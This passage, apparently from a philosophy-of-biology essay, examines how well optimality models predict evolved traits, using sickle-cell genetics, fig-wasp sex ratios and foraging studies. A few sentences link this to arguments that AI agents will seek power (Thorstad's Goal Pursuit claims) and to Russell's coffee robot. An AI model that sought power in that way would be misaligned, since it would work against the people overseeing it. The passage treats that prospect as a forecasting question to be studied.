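*Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2022) develops a related idea, the drift-barrier hypothesis. Selection can refine a trait only until the next improvement is too small to outweigh chance, so large populations should get closer to perfection than small ones.

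### What Gould thought variation must be like

Gould thought that limits on variation bear on how far selection is creative, a bigger question than whether organisms are optimal. Darwinians usually hold that selection creates new forms as well as removing bad ones. Gould argued that selection can be the sole creative force only if variation is plentiful, comes in small steps and has no direction of its own.

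If useful variants are scarce, what evolves depends largely on which of them happen to arise. If one mutation can produce a finished organ, the mutation creates the organ and selection only preserves it. And if most mutations change a trait in the same direction, the trait may move that way with little help from selection. Mutations can be biased in this way even if they have no tendency to be useful. For example, they might lengthen limbs far more often than they shorten them.

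Sober discusses a thought experiment, suggested by the psychologist Paul Bloom, that challenges this way of dividing the credit. In one imagined history, early humans varied among a vast number of possible language faculties, and selection eliminated all but one. In the other, constraints on the human body meant that only two variants ever existed: no language, and the language faculty we have. Selection favoured the fittest available variant in both histories, but it seems to have contributed more in the first.

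Sober denies that this lets us compare the power of selection with that of constraints. Constraints rule out every conceivable variant that never arose, and we can always conceive of more, so we could make constraints look as important as we liked. He is right that there is no overall measure, but Gould's conditions still matter a great deal for prediction. Working out the best language faculty would have been enough to predict the outcome in the first history, but nearly useless in the second without a list of the two variants.

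### Putting the constraints into the model

In 1978 Maynard Smith answered such complaints by treating constraints as part of an optimality model's feasible set. For the fruit flies, a modeller can assume that each female has a fixed number of eggs and ask how best to divide them between early and late life.

Sober thinks this answer works for mechanical trade-offs, development and ancestry. If adaptationism claims only that the fittest available trait evolves, these are not counterexamples, because they only determine which traits are available. He thinks the answer fails for genetic constraints, as in the case of the sickle-cell gene, where being a carrier is the fittest available trait but does not spread to the whole population.

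A determined modeller could absorb even this by treating the gene's frequency, rather than a person's blood, as the thing that varies. Average fitness in the population is

$$\bar{W}(q) = 1 - s(1-q)^2 - tq^2,$$

and it is highest at exactly $q = s/(s+t)$. So selection does find an optimum here. But nobody could have predicted it by asking which blood would be best for a person exposed to malaria, and it leaves most people unprotected and some with a deadly disease.

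The rescue also fails when a trait depends on more than one gene. Patrick Moran found two-gene models in which average fitness falls until the population reaches equilibrium, as the economist Reinhard Selten recalls in a 1994 talk written with the biologist Peter Hammerstein (Nobel Prize website, 2017). Samuel Karlin later showed that these models were not exceptional. Sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations of genes, so the offspring of very fit parents may be no fitter than anyone else's.

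### The phenotypic gambit

Biologists who study behaviour seldom know which genes are involved. They usually assume that each strategy has its own version of a single gene and that every individual has one copy, so offspring take after their parent. Under those assumptions, the fittest strategy spreads. In 1984 Grafen named this approach the "phenotypic gambit" (an organism's phenotype is its observable traits). The assumptions are usually false for animals that reproduce sexually, but biologists who use the gambit are betting that the error will not matter much.

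The gambit fails badly for sickle-cell anaemia, since it predicts that everyone will be a carrier. But cases in which carriers do best seem to be rare, and for most behaviours nobody knows enough to build a proper genetic model, so the gambit is a sensible way to start. It is weaker support for a firm prediction about a particular trait whose genetics nobody has examined.

### When mutations remove the constraint

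Some constraints do not last. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith imagine a copying error that puts A and S side by side on the same chromosome. Even people with two copies of this double gene might resist malaria without becoming anaemic, and they would pass the combination to all their children.

In humans this is hypothetical, but something similar has happened in mosquitoes. *An ace-1 gene duplication resorbs the fitness cost associated with resistance* describes it in *Anopheles gambiae*, the main mosquito that spreads malaria. One version of the mosquito's *ace-1* gene protects it from certain insecticides but harms it where nobody sprays. Since a mosquito may pass through both kinds of area, one resistant copy and one ordinary copy can be the best combination. As with sickle-cell carriers, half the offspring of two such mosquitoes lack this combination. A duplication that puts both versions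 on one chromosome solves this problem. *Heterogeneous gene duplications can be adaptive because they permanently associate overdominant alleles* credits J. B. S. Haldane with suggesting this possibility in 1954. *Despite structural identity, ace-1 heterogenous duplication resistance alleles are quite diverse* reports at least nine different mixed duplications in two mosquito populations.

The solution sometimes replaces one genetic constraint with another. *Forty Years of Erratic Insecticide Resistance Evolution in the Mosquito Culex pipiens* found that one or two mixed duplications began to spread in another mosquito species in the early 1990s. In laboratory tests, they severely harmed any mosquito that inherited two copies of the same duplication.

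Hammerstein developed the general idea into his streetcar theory of evolution, which he published in full in 1996. The streetcar stops whenever selection has done all it can with a population's current gene versions, perhaps far from the best trait. New mutations are passengers who get on and may set it moving again. At the last stop, no further mutation can change the population's traits. Hammerstein and Selten proved that in a standard two-gene model the last stop must be a Nash equilibrium, where no individual would do better with another strategy, given what the others do. If fitness doesn't depend on what others do, every individual there has the best available trait.

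This is a strong answer to Moran's examples, since it uses the same kind of genetic model that produced them. But the theorem describes where evolution ends up if it settles down at all, as Selten noted in the talk. It doesn't show how long that takes. For evolution to get there, the right mutations have to arise, and the environment has to stay much the same in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open empirical question whether these conditions hold often enough in nature to justify optimality models.

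### When a constraint is a rival explanation

Whether a constraint competes with selection as an explanation depends on what someone is trying to explain. A fruit fly's fixed number of eggs explains why she doesn't lay many both early and late in life. It is only a background condition for explaining why she lays most of them early rather than late.

Sometimes the two compete to explain the same trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the female orgasm. In 1979 Donald Symons proposed that it exists because selection strongly favoured orgasm in males, and the tissue responsible forms in embryos before the sexes diverge. The alternative is that selection favoured it directly in women. A biologist who assumed from the start that it must benefit women, and treated development as background, would never test Symons's explanation. In 2005 the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd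 compared the evidence, and her analysis supported Symons.

Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith argue that selection looks most powerful over intermediate periods. Over a few generations, the details of inheritance often limit what selection can do. Over much longer periods, mutations can remove those limits, but if one considers every conceivable form of life, ancestry and development explain why so few of them have appeared.

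They illustrate the difference with genes whose activity depends on which parent they came from. Suppose a gene makes a fetus take more from its mother. Her other children may have different fathers, so the father's copy benefits from a higher level of activity than the mother's copy does. Models that look for the final stable state predict that the mother's copy will end up switched off. Models that follow one mutation at a time show that a mutation that switches off the father's copy can spread instead if the gene starts out more active than is best for either copy, because any reduction then helps.

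The first kind of model rests on an unstated assumption that small adjustments to the gene's activity are far more common than mutations that switch off one parent's copy, so selection will already have corrected the excess. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith find this assumption reasonable, but say it would have been hard to notice without the conflicting result.

A biologist explaining an existing trait can often discover such an assumption when two models disagree. Forecasters of evolution or AI systems have no finished trait to check their models against, and have to know beforehand which variants will arise, in what order, and which constraints will last.

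## Sex ratios in wasps: an optimality model that predicts well

Biologists often cite sex ratios as a case where an optimality model succeeds. A sex ratio here means the proportion of sons among an animal's offspring. Wasps suit such a model because a mother can control the sex of each egg. The eggs she fertilizes become daughters, and the rest become sons.

### Fisher's argument and Hamilton's exception

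In most species parents have sons and daughters in roughly equal numbers, and Ronald Fisher gave the usual explanation in 1930. Every animal in these species has one father and one mother, so the males as a group have exactly as many offspring as the females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females have 160 young. The average female has 2 and the average male has 8, so parents who produced extra sons get more grandchildren. *Beyond sex allocation*, an article on mating in parasitic wasps, explains that the rarer sex has the advantage in mating. A tendency to have sons therefore spreads until males are no longer rare. If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, the tendency stops spreading when parents devote equal resources to each sex, which means two daughters for every son.

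The best ratio therefore depends on what other parents do, so biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no alternative can beat once nearly all parents follow it.

W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that Fisher's argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. In many wasp species, males compete only where they hatch. A female fig wasp, for example, enters a fig through an opening so tight that she often loses her wings and part of her antennae. She pollinates the flowers inside, lays eggs in many of them, one per flower, and in most species dies there. Her sons mate with the young females in the same fig and chew a hole in its wall, through which the females leave to find other figs.

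If a wasp is the only mother in a fig, her sons compete only with one another for mates. Once she has enough sons to fertilize all her daughters, another son adds no grandchildren, but another daughter does. Hamilton called this local mate competition and worked out the best sex ratio for any number of mothers.

### Deriving the best proportion of sons

Suppose $n$ mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one fig. All but one of them lay a proportion $r$ of sons, and the remaining mother lays a proportion $x$. Her daughters are proportional to $1-x$. Her sons make up $x/(x+(n-1)r)$ of the males in the fig, and if mating is random they father that share of the next generation. Adding up her grandchildren through daughters and through sons gives

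$$W(x) = (1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(n-1)r}\,\Big[(1-x)+(n-1)(1-r)\Big].$$

At the stable ratio, a mother who does what everyone else does cannot gain by changing slightly. So we differentiate $W$ with respect to $x$, set $x=r$, and require the result to be zero:

$$-1-\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(n-1)(1-r)}{nr}=0.$$

The first term is the daughter she gives up to have another son. The second is her sons' share of the matings with that daughter, and the third is the matings that the additional son takes from other mothers' sons. Solving for $r$ gives Hamilton's result, which *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* states in the same form:

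$$r^*=\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

Wasps need a correction. When brothers and sisters mate, a mother becomes more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, because sons have no father. This makes daughters more valuable to her. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the correction that Hamilton published in 1979. It multiplies the simple ratio by $(1+F)/(1+2F)$, where $F$ measures how inbred the population is. If every fig has $n$ mothers, $F$ is $1/(4n-3)$, and the best ratio becomes

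$$r^*=\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{n(4n-1)}.$$

| Mothers in the fig | Best proportion of sons | Corrected for inbreeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With very many mothers, brothers rarely compete with each other, so the model gives Fisher's answer. The zero for a single mother means just enough sons to mate with her daughters, who would go unmated if she had none.

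In real species, the number of mothers varies from fig to fig. In 1985, Edward Herre adapted the formula by using the number of mothers in each fig for the first part and the species' average for the inbreeding correction. The adapted formula also predicts that two mothers sharing a fig will lay fewer sons if their species averages fewer mothers per fig.

### Counting sons in figs

The theory is unusually easy to test in fig wasps. The dead mothers often stay in the fig, so a biologist can open it just before the young leave and count both generations. An experimenter can also cover young figs with mesh bags and let in a chosen number of females.

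Hamilton did the first kind of study and found that the wasps had far fewer sons than his corrected formula required. He wrote that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified." Herre's *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987), however, reports evidence from thirteen species in which the sex ratios of broods from one or two mothers agreed qualitatively with the theory.

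People often quote round figures for the typical share of sons in fig wasps. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives about 10% with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four. The simple formula comes close for two and four mothers, predicting 25% and 37.5%. But these wasps are inbred, and the formula corrected for inbreeding predicts only 21% and 35%.

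Greeff and Kjellberg's more careful comparison uses 36 data sets on 25 species. The model nearly always predicts the direction of change correctly. The proportion of sons fell instead of rising as predicted in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, and in one of the 25 that included figs with three.

The predicted amounts are less accurate, and most of the errors are in the same direction. With two mothers, 16 of 24 species had fewer sons than the formula predicts, and with three mothers, 17 of 20 did. The proportion of sons fell short by an average of 0.015 with two mothers and 0.043 with three, or about three and nine sons in a brood of 200. These errors are small for such a simple formula, but random counting error would not produce such a consistent bias toward daughters.

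Greeff and Kjellberg consider eleven explanations for the missing sons and rule out only four. Mothers sometimes fight to the death inside the fig, so a fig with two dead mothers may contain only one large brood. Greeff and Kjellberg think this happened in the species Hamilton studied. Some figs contain two species of wasp that look alike, so researchers count too many competitors. In one species, 23% of male larvae died but only 4% of female larvae, so the proportion of sons was lower among surviving adults than among the eggs. In another species, more females died. Biologists can check these explanations species by species.

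For lone mothers, the theory predicts little more than "just enough sons", which can fit almost any low figure until someone measures how many males a brood needs. Lone mothers average about 12% sons across 39 species. One extension of Hamilton's model predicts fewer sons than biologists have ever observed, probably because it underestimates how many males a brood needs. A brood needs males to dig the exit as well as to mate. In one species, a single male managed to dig it 63% of the time, and four males managed it 89% of the time.

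Some wasps that don't live in figs depart much further from the formula. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* reports an average of only 3.2% males in 110 broods of a species whose mothers share a host. The proportion of males rose with the number of mothers, as the formula predicts, but stayed far below the predicted values.

Theorists have responded by adding to the model. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, show that cooperation between related females can favour still more daughters. After experiments had shown that some wasps respond differently to sharing with sisters than with strangers, Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, worked out how a mother should respond. Agreement with those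 experiments is weak support for the model because they prompted it, but biologists can test it on other species. Results from fig-dwelling wasps are mixed. One species that enters figs without pollinating them produces fewer sons when the mothers are related. Three pollinating species made no such adjustment, even though sisters often share a fig in one of them.

### A wasp that doesn't need to count

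A mother might shift her sex ratio in the right direction without noticing how many other mothers are in the fig. Females lay mostly sons first and mostly daughters afterwards, as experimenters found by killing them at different times after they entered. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, researchers killed mothers of five species after one hour, when 66 to 70% of their offspring were male. Mothers left to finish laying had 14 to 21% sons.

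Suppose a female lays 20 sons and then up to 160 daughters. Alone, she has 11% sons. If two such females share a fig with room for 200 eggs, each lays 20 sons and 80 daughters, or 20% sons, which is close to the corrected prediction of 21%. The proportion of sons rises because the females run out of room before laying all their daughters, not because either responds to the other.

This is the sort of mundane explanation that Barash overlooked in his bluebirds, and a rise in the proportion of sons cannot rule it out. But it is incomplete, because Greeff and Kjellberg found 13 species in which each mother laid more sons when other mothers were present, which running out of room cannot explain. Selection may also have favoured the sequence itself, since it occurs in three groups of fig wasps whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago, and it produces a tolerable sex ratio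 in many situations. If selection shaped such a simple rule, though, the formula describes roughly what the rule achieves, and we should expect the wasps' sex ratios to depart from the formula wherever the rule works badly.

Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, found such errors in *Ceratosolen arabicus*, which pollinates the sycamore fig. They put single females into figs, either alone or about half an hour after a female of another species. The other species' sons don't compete with a *C. arabicus* female's sons for mates, so her best proportion of sons should not change. Females on their own produced 10% sons. They produced 16% with a more distantly related species and 25% with a closer relative, which is roughly the best proportion for a fig shared with another *C. arabicus* female. The team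 estimated that the extra sons reduced mothers' fitness by 5% and 12% respectively, not counting the loss from laying fewer eggs.

The experiment covered only 20 broods, and the cost estimates assume that the lone females' sex ratio was optimal. Still, the differences were large, and the statistical comparison strongly favoured an effect of the closer relative.

### Conditions a species meets often

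Herre thought that a species should come closest to the optimal sex ratio in the conditions it meets most often, because selection can only improve responses to situations that occur. If nearly every fig has one mother, selection has few chances to improve how females behave when two share a fig.

This idea is sensible and would help show where to trust an optimality model. The averages in Greeff and Kjellberg's review fit it, since many species seldom have three mothers in a fig and the errors are larger in figs that do. But hidden deaths, fights and mixed species could also cause larger errors in crowded figs. Greeff and colleagues also dispute part of Herre's evidence, because one of his wasps, *Pegoscapus gemellus*, turned out to be two species. Some apparent adjustments to other mothers may therefore have been mistakes like those of *C. arabicus*.

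Their experiment shows that wasps do not always adapt to a situation they meet often. *C. arabicus* has shared about 15% of its figs with the close relative for at least 750 generations, yet each time it produces the wrong sex ratio, which lowers its fitness by an estimated 12%. The authors suggest that females cannot tell the two species apart, perhaps because their antennae break as they enter the fig. If so, any change that stopped a mother from reacting to the other species would also stop her from reacting to her own.

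West and Sheldon (2002), in *Constraints in the Evolution of Sex Ratio Adjustment*, tested how much such information matters across many species. They studied a different decision from Hamilton's. Many parasitic wasps lay sons on small hosts and daughters on large ones, because daughters gain more from growing large. Some of these wasps kill or paralyze the host when they lay, so the mother can judge from its size how much food her young will have. Others let the host keep growing, so its size at laying is a poorer guide.

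In 65 studies of 56 species, wasps mostly adjusted their sex ratios in the predicted direction. Host size explained about 19% of the variation in sex ratio when the mother killed or paralyzed the host, but only 5% when she did not. Birds cannot set an egg's sex by choosing whether to fertilize it. But in a few bird species where grown offspring of one sex help their parents, the parents' need for help explained about 16% of the variation, although many biologists had doubted that birds could adjust the ratio at all. So an animal's information about its situation can matter as much as the mechanism that determines sex. These percentages measure how reliably the ratio follows a cue, not how close it comes to an optimum, which nobody had calculated for most of these species.

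### Orzack and Sober's test

The fig wasp results support the claim that selection shaped sex ratios. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) argued that biologists too often confuse this claim with a much stronger one, that selection alone is enough to explain the trait and that the trait is the best one available. For example, selection is an important cause of the sickle-cell gene's frequency, but it cannot give everyone the best combination of gene copies. They define adaptationism as the view that the stronger claim is true of most traits above the level of molecules.

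To test that claim for one trait, a biologist first builds a model that includes selection but leaves out influences such as mutation, chance and genetic constraints. Orzack and Sober call this a censored model. Its predictions must match the data in size as well as direction, within statistical error. The biologist then adds the other influences. If they don't significantly improve the predictions, selection is a sufficient explanation.

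Individual mothers must match the prediction too. If half the mothers in a population lay 11% sons and half lay 31%, the average is the predicted 21%, though no mother behaves optimally. Selection may have set the average, but something else would have to explain why the mothers differ.

*Oviposition but Not Sex Allocation Is Associated with Transcriptomic Changes in Females* credits Orzack and colleagues with finding that females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, differ genetically in how well they adjust their sex ratios when they share a host. So the best response had not spread to the whole population. Later work found less genetic variation than mutation alone should produce, perhaps because selection removes mutations in these genes for their effects on other traits. This may be the best-studied species for sex ratios, but Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues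 wrote in *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* (2020) that biologists know remarkably little about the genes involved.

Fig wasps haven't passed the test either. Most studies counted all the offspring in a fig together, which mixes several mothers' broods when females share the fig, and Greeff and Kjellberg found no study of whether the differences between females are inherited. Greeff and Newman (2010), in *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, came closer by using genetics to separate the mothers' broods. Females responded to the size of both their own brood and the others', a more sophisticated adjustment than the running-out-of-room explanation requires. But large broods had too few sons, which reduced fitness by a median of about 1%.

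According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orzack and Sober searched the literature extensively and found only four analyses that met their standard. They wanted biologists to assemble many more and see how often selection proved sufficient. That would require a fair way to choose which traits and species to include. *Optimality Explanations* observes that few biologists, if any, use optimality models to test adaptationism in this way.

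In *Testing Adaptationism* (1996), Brandon and Rausher objected that both the definition and the test were seriously flawed. They argued that whether selection was the only important cause of a trait is a separate question from whether the trait is optimal, so an optimality model is the wrong tool for answering the first. They also disputed how Orzack and Sober compare the accuracy of the two models.

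Orzack and Sober replied the same year. They had already acknowledged in 1994 that selection can be the only force at work even where no optimal trait exists, and they kept optimality in their definition. In *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a review of a book they edited in 2001, Millstein quotes them as still defining adaptationism by both claims together. Brandon and Rausher are right that a failed test leaves open which claim is false. But the combined claim is the useful one for prediction. Even if selection was the only cause of a trait, we could predict the trait by working out what is best only if selection also reaches the best.

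Godfrey-Smith raised a more practical problem, which is that adding influences to a model can usually improve its fit to the same data, even if some of those influences are not real. Biologists can reduce this problem by penalizing a model for each additional quantity they have to estimate, as Greeff and colleagues did when they compared nine models of their wasps' broods. In the 2001 book, Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West agreed that fig wasps seldom match the theory quantitatively, but argued that nobody can interpret a match or a mismatch without also testing the model's assumptions, such as equal numbers of eggs.

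### Direction and amount

Under Hamilton's formula, selection strongly favours a shift toward daughters but is much weaker near the optimum, so the direction of the shift is much easier to predict than the exact sex ratio. If one of two mothers in a fig lays the optimal 25% sons, the other loses 11% of her possible fitness by laying 50% sons, but less than 1% by laying 20%. For a lone mother in a population where everyone else lays half sons, Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that laying only 10% sons raises fitness by 80%.

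Natural selection could still remove quite small errors in a large, unchanging population, but the best number of sons also varies from fig to fig. In one of Greeff and Kjellberg's examples, a mother with 210 eggs should lay 45 sons, and any number from 42 to 48 lowers her fitness by at most about 0.1%. If the other mother lays slightly fewer eggs and slightly more sons, the best number becomes 44. A female would have to know what the other mother was laying to get the number exactly right, and she would gain almost nothing by it.

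Many models, including Hamilton's simple formula, the corrected formula and the rule of laying sons first, predict a higher proportion of sons when more mothers share a fig. The ratio did not fall in 31 of the 33 data sets, which supports this shared prediction but does little to show which model is right.

The wasp results bear on Thorstad's three claims, though neither biologists nor writers on AI seem to have made the connection. Goal Pursuit predicts only that agents will seek power, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also predicts how much they will seek. The wasps give some support to predicting the direction of behavior from what would be best, at least where biologists know what counts as success and how the animals compete. To predict amounts, Hamilton's successors needed much more information about each species, including which wasps share a fig, which eggs are laid first and how many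 larvae die, and their predictions were still slightly wrong.

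## Diet choice in foraging animals: when optimality models fail

Hamilton's formula usually predicts the direction in which wasps will shift their sex ratios, and often comes close to predicting the size of the shift. Models of how animals feed have also predicted the direction of changes well, but they have been much worse at predicting the size, and one of their simplest predictions has failed consistently.

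Ecologists had long asked how animals choose their food. The first papers to ask how animals should choose it appeared in 1966, according to *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory* (Green, 1989). This approach became known as optimal foraging theory, and the diet model is one of its two basic models.

### The diet model

The animal in the model meets prey one item at a time, at random, and either attacks or moves on. It can't search while handling an item, and handling includes killing and eating the prey. It recognizes each type of prey immediately, and knows how much energy each type provides, how long each takes to handle and how often it will meet each. The model assumes that the animal maximizes its long-run average rate of energy intake.

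Suppose there are two types of prey. Let $E_1$ be the energy in one item of the better type, $h_1$ its handling time, and $\lambda_1$ the number of such items the animal meets per unit of searching time. Let $E_2$, $h_2$ and $\lambda_2$ be the same quantities for the poorer type. The animal always takes the better prey, and takes the poorer prey with probability $a$. Its average intake is the energy it gains divided by the time it spends searching and handling:

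$$R(a)=\frac{\lambda_1E_1+a\lambda_2E_2}{1+\lambda_1h_1+a\lambda_2h_2}.$$

Taking more of the poorer prey raises this average only if

$$\frac{E_2}{h_2}>\frac{\lambda_1E_1}{1+\lambda_1h_1}.$$

The left side is the energy the animal gains per unit of time while handling a poorer item. The right side is the average rate it would get by taking only the better prey.

Suppose the better prey provides 10 units of energy and takes 2 seconds to handle, while the poorer prey provides 3 units and takes 4 seconds, or 0.75 units per second of handling. If the animal meets a better item every 10 seconds of searching ($\lambda_1=0.1$), eating only the better prey yields 0.83 units per second, so it should ignore the poorer prey. If it meets one only every 20 seconds ($\lambda_1=0.05$), eating only the better prey yields 0.45 units per second, so it should eat both. The threshold is about one better item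 every 11 seconds.

Neither $\lambda_2$ nor $a$ appears in the condition, so the abundance of the poorer prey should not affect whether the animal takes it. Except exactly at the switching point, the best value of $a$ is either 0 or 1, which means the animal should take every poorer item it encounters or none of them.

Russell's coffee robot follows the same kind of rule, pressing the button unless the penalty for doing so exceeds a threshold. No one seems to have pointed out the similarity.

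### Great tits and a moving belt

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) offered five captive great tits two types of prey, both made from mealworms, on a moving belt. When both types were scarce, the birds took either. When the better type came by more often, they ignored much of the poorer type, however common it was. This agreed with the model, except that the birds did not switch in a single step. The researchers suggested that the birds were still sampling the poorer prey to find out how common and how profitable each type was.

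Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with the prey in random order, so that a bird could not predict the next item. The birds ate the better prey in 95% of cases. In 77% of cases below the switching point, their consumption of the poorer prey did not differ significantly from always attacking it. Above that point, it differed in 67% of cases, but no bird ever gave up the poorer prey completely.

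A gradual switch might persist partly because the errors reduce the animal's intake only slightly. In the example with a better item every 10 seconds, suppose poorer items are equally common. An animal that wrongly takes all of them gets 0.81 units per second instead of 0.83, a loss of 2.5%. If it takes half of them, it loses about 1.4%. Selection against such small losses is weak, as it is for the wasp that lays a few sons too many.

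Limited information can also produce a gradual switch. *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000) describes simulated predators that know only how much prey is within range of their senses. Since prey numbers vary from place to place, a predator may pass up poor items in one spot and take them in another. Its chance of taking a poor item declines gradually as better prey becomes more common. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, adds that the all-or-nothing prediction no longer holds if an animal's choices vary even slightly. Because a gradual switch has so many possible causes, it is poor evidence for any one of them.

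### Prey that can get away

Sih and Christensen reviewed tests of the diet model in 2001 and found that it predicted less well for animals that hunt mobile prey. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence and increases predation* gives their two explanations. One is that researchers often measure handling time only from capture, leaving out the chase. Suppose each better item in the example also takes a 6-second chase. Its total handling time is then 8 seconds, and at one item every 10 seconds the better prey alone yields only 0.56 units per second. The animal should now take the poorer prey, but a researcher who had not timed the chase would wrongly conclude that it had chosen badly.

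Their other explanation is that a predator's diet may depend more on what it can catch than on what it chooses. A predator that attacks everything it meets will still eat mostly slow prey.

The model works better for crabs that eat mussels, which don't run away. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic experiment in which shore crabs with an unlimited supply of mussels chose ones close to the predicted best size. When mussels of that size became scarce, the crabs also took less valuable ones, both larger and smaller. According to the article, however, laboratory tests remove most of the limits that crabs face in nature.

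A predator's diet can be misleading about its preferences, even when its prey seldom flees. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* discusses wasps that stock their nests with cicadas, which mostly rely on hiding. One wasp species in Arizona never brought home two kinds of much smaller cicada. Few of these small cicadas were still alive when the wasps were hunting, so their absence from the nests doesn't show that the wasps preferred large prey.

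### Staying too long

The other basic model concerns food that comes in patches, such as berries on bushes. As an animal uses up a patch, its rate of gain falls. If $g(t)$ is the energy it has gained after time $t$ in a patch and $\tau$ is the time it takes to reach the next one, its average intake is $g(t)/(t+\tau)$. This is highest when

$$g'(t)=\frac{g(t)}{t+\tau}.$$

According to the marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate for the whole area, including travel time. Animals should therefore stay longer when patches are farther apart, and Stephens reports that they do in almost every case studied.

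Predictions of how long animals stay in a food patch are less accurate. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, found that animals missed the predicted optimum in 23 of 26 studies. They mostly stayed too long in 19 of these and mostly left too early in only two. Bluegill sunfish, for example, stayed between 4% and 157% longer than predicted. Random errors would not go so heavily in one direction, so Nonacs concluded that the model leaves out something fundamental.

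Nonacs suspected that danger and hunger might explain why animals stay in a food patch longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. In his simulations, a predator may be hiding in a patch. The longer an animal has fed there unharmed, the safer the patch probably is, while each move to another patch carries a 5% chance of death. An animal that weighs these risks against its energy reserves stays longer than the theorem predicts.

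Many of the 26 studies took place in laboratories, so this explanation works only if captive animals behave as if predators might still be nearby. One result from Nonacs's survey, that blue jays overstayed more if they had eaten beforehand, supports the part about hunger.

Animals may stay too long in a patch for a simpler reason. Suppose an animal gains $g(t)=10t/(t+4)$ units of food after $t$ seconds in a patch, and travel between patches takes 4 seconds. It then maximizes its average intake by staying 4 seconds. Staying 2 seconds too long lowers that average by 4%, but leaving 2 seconds too early lowers it by 11%. An animal that can't judge the moment exactly should therefore err toward staying.

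### The wrong measure and the missing options

Energy gained per unit of time is only a stand-in for fitness, since an animal that feeds quickly may be killed by a predator. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes young bluegill sunfish that leave food-rich open water for safer shallows when bass are around, and grasshoppers that switch from nutritious grasses to poorer plants to avoid spiders.

Average food intake also doesn't reflect the chance of starving. Imagine a bird that needs 12 units of food to survive the night. One feeding site always provides 10 units, and another provides 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 10 units, but the bird will certainly die if it chooses the reliable site. Stephens describes a 1980 experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, a small American bird, that fits this reasoning. Juncos that were getting enough food preferred a fixed reward, while underfed juncos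 preferred a variable one. A model based only on average energy predicts no preference in either case.

The diet model also assumes that an animal can only attack or ignore the prey it meets. Real animals can change which prey they meet by searching somewhere else, or even just by looking up instead of down. Pierce and Ollason (1987) point out in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* that predators can also search for and handle prey more efficiently when they are hungry, though the usual models treat search and handling rates as fixed.

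Sometimes an animal seems to follow a rule of thumb that works badly in the experiment. In one common design, an animal chooses at fixed intervals between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Its choice doesn't affect when the next offer comes, so the larger reward always gives more food per hour. Yet animals tend to prefer the quick one. Stephens (2008) argued that such either-or choices are poor models of foraging. In nature, an animal usually meets one item while other food remains available in the background. Taking a quick item lets it return to searching sooner, so an animal that prefers quick rewards may lose little food. The fig wasps that lay extra sons in response to a harmless species may be making a similar mistake.

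### Epicycles

By 1986 Stephens and Krebs had tabulated 125 studies of foraging and found only 11 in which the results clearly matched the models' quantitative predictions. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because about 64% of the studies had not been designed to test those predictions quantitatively. A year later, Pierce and Ollason nevertheless concluded that no optimality model of foraging had any support.

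Pierce and Ollason compare optimal foraging theory to the old astronomy that had planets circling the Earth. Astronomers predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, but the underlying picture was wrong. Their main example of an epicycle in biology is a 1977 experiment in which Richard Cowie's great tits stayed in patches longer than predicted. Cowie then revised his predictions to include the difference in energy birds use when travelling and searching, which he had at first treated as unimportant. The new predictions fitted, and he concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason object that he should have measured this energy use experimentally first.

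This criticism is fair, and Morton and colleagues deserved a similar one for their untested idea about spare female bluebirds. Nonacs's survey strengthens it, because if animals of many kinds overstay, an explanation that works for one set of great tits may predict their behaviour without identifying its cause.

Pierce and Ollason also claim that nobody can test such models even in principle, because we can learn which options and features of the environment matter to an animal only by watching the behaviour we want to explain. Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies shows that this goes too far. He studied how long males wait for females at one cowpat before moving to another. As Potochnik recounts, he separately measured how often females arrived at pats of different ages and how long a male took to find a new pat. These measurements confirmed that the pattern of waiting times gave all the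 males equal opportunities to mate. But Parker's males ended copulation 14% sooner than the marginal value theorem predicts, according to Nonacs's survey.

Pierce and Ollason also make a stronger objection. If an animal must feed and avoid predators at the same time, we have no reason to expect it to do either as well as possible. Thorstad similarly argues that people who also value other things do not maximize their wealth.

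In a reply in the same issue, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel accused them of attacking a straw man, but agreed with some of their complaints about foraging studies. Another critic complained that the theory lacked rivals and suggested that animals might settle for whatever is good enough. Nonacs and Dill later replied that optimality generates competing models that biologists can test, and that "good enough" is too vague to refute. They are right that it generates testable models, but like Mayr's defence of persistence, this reply leaves the assumption that the models share untested.

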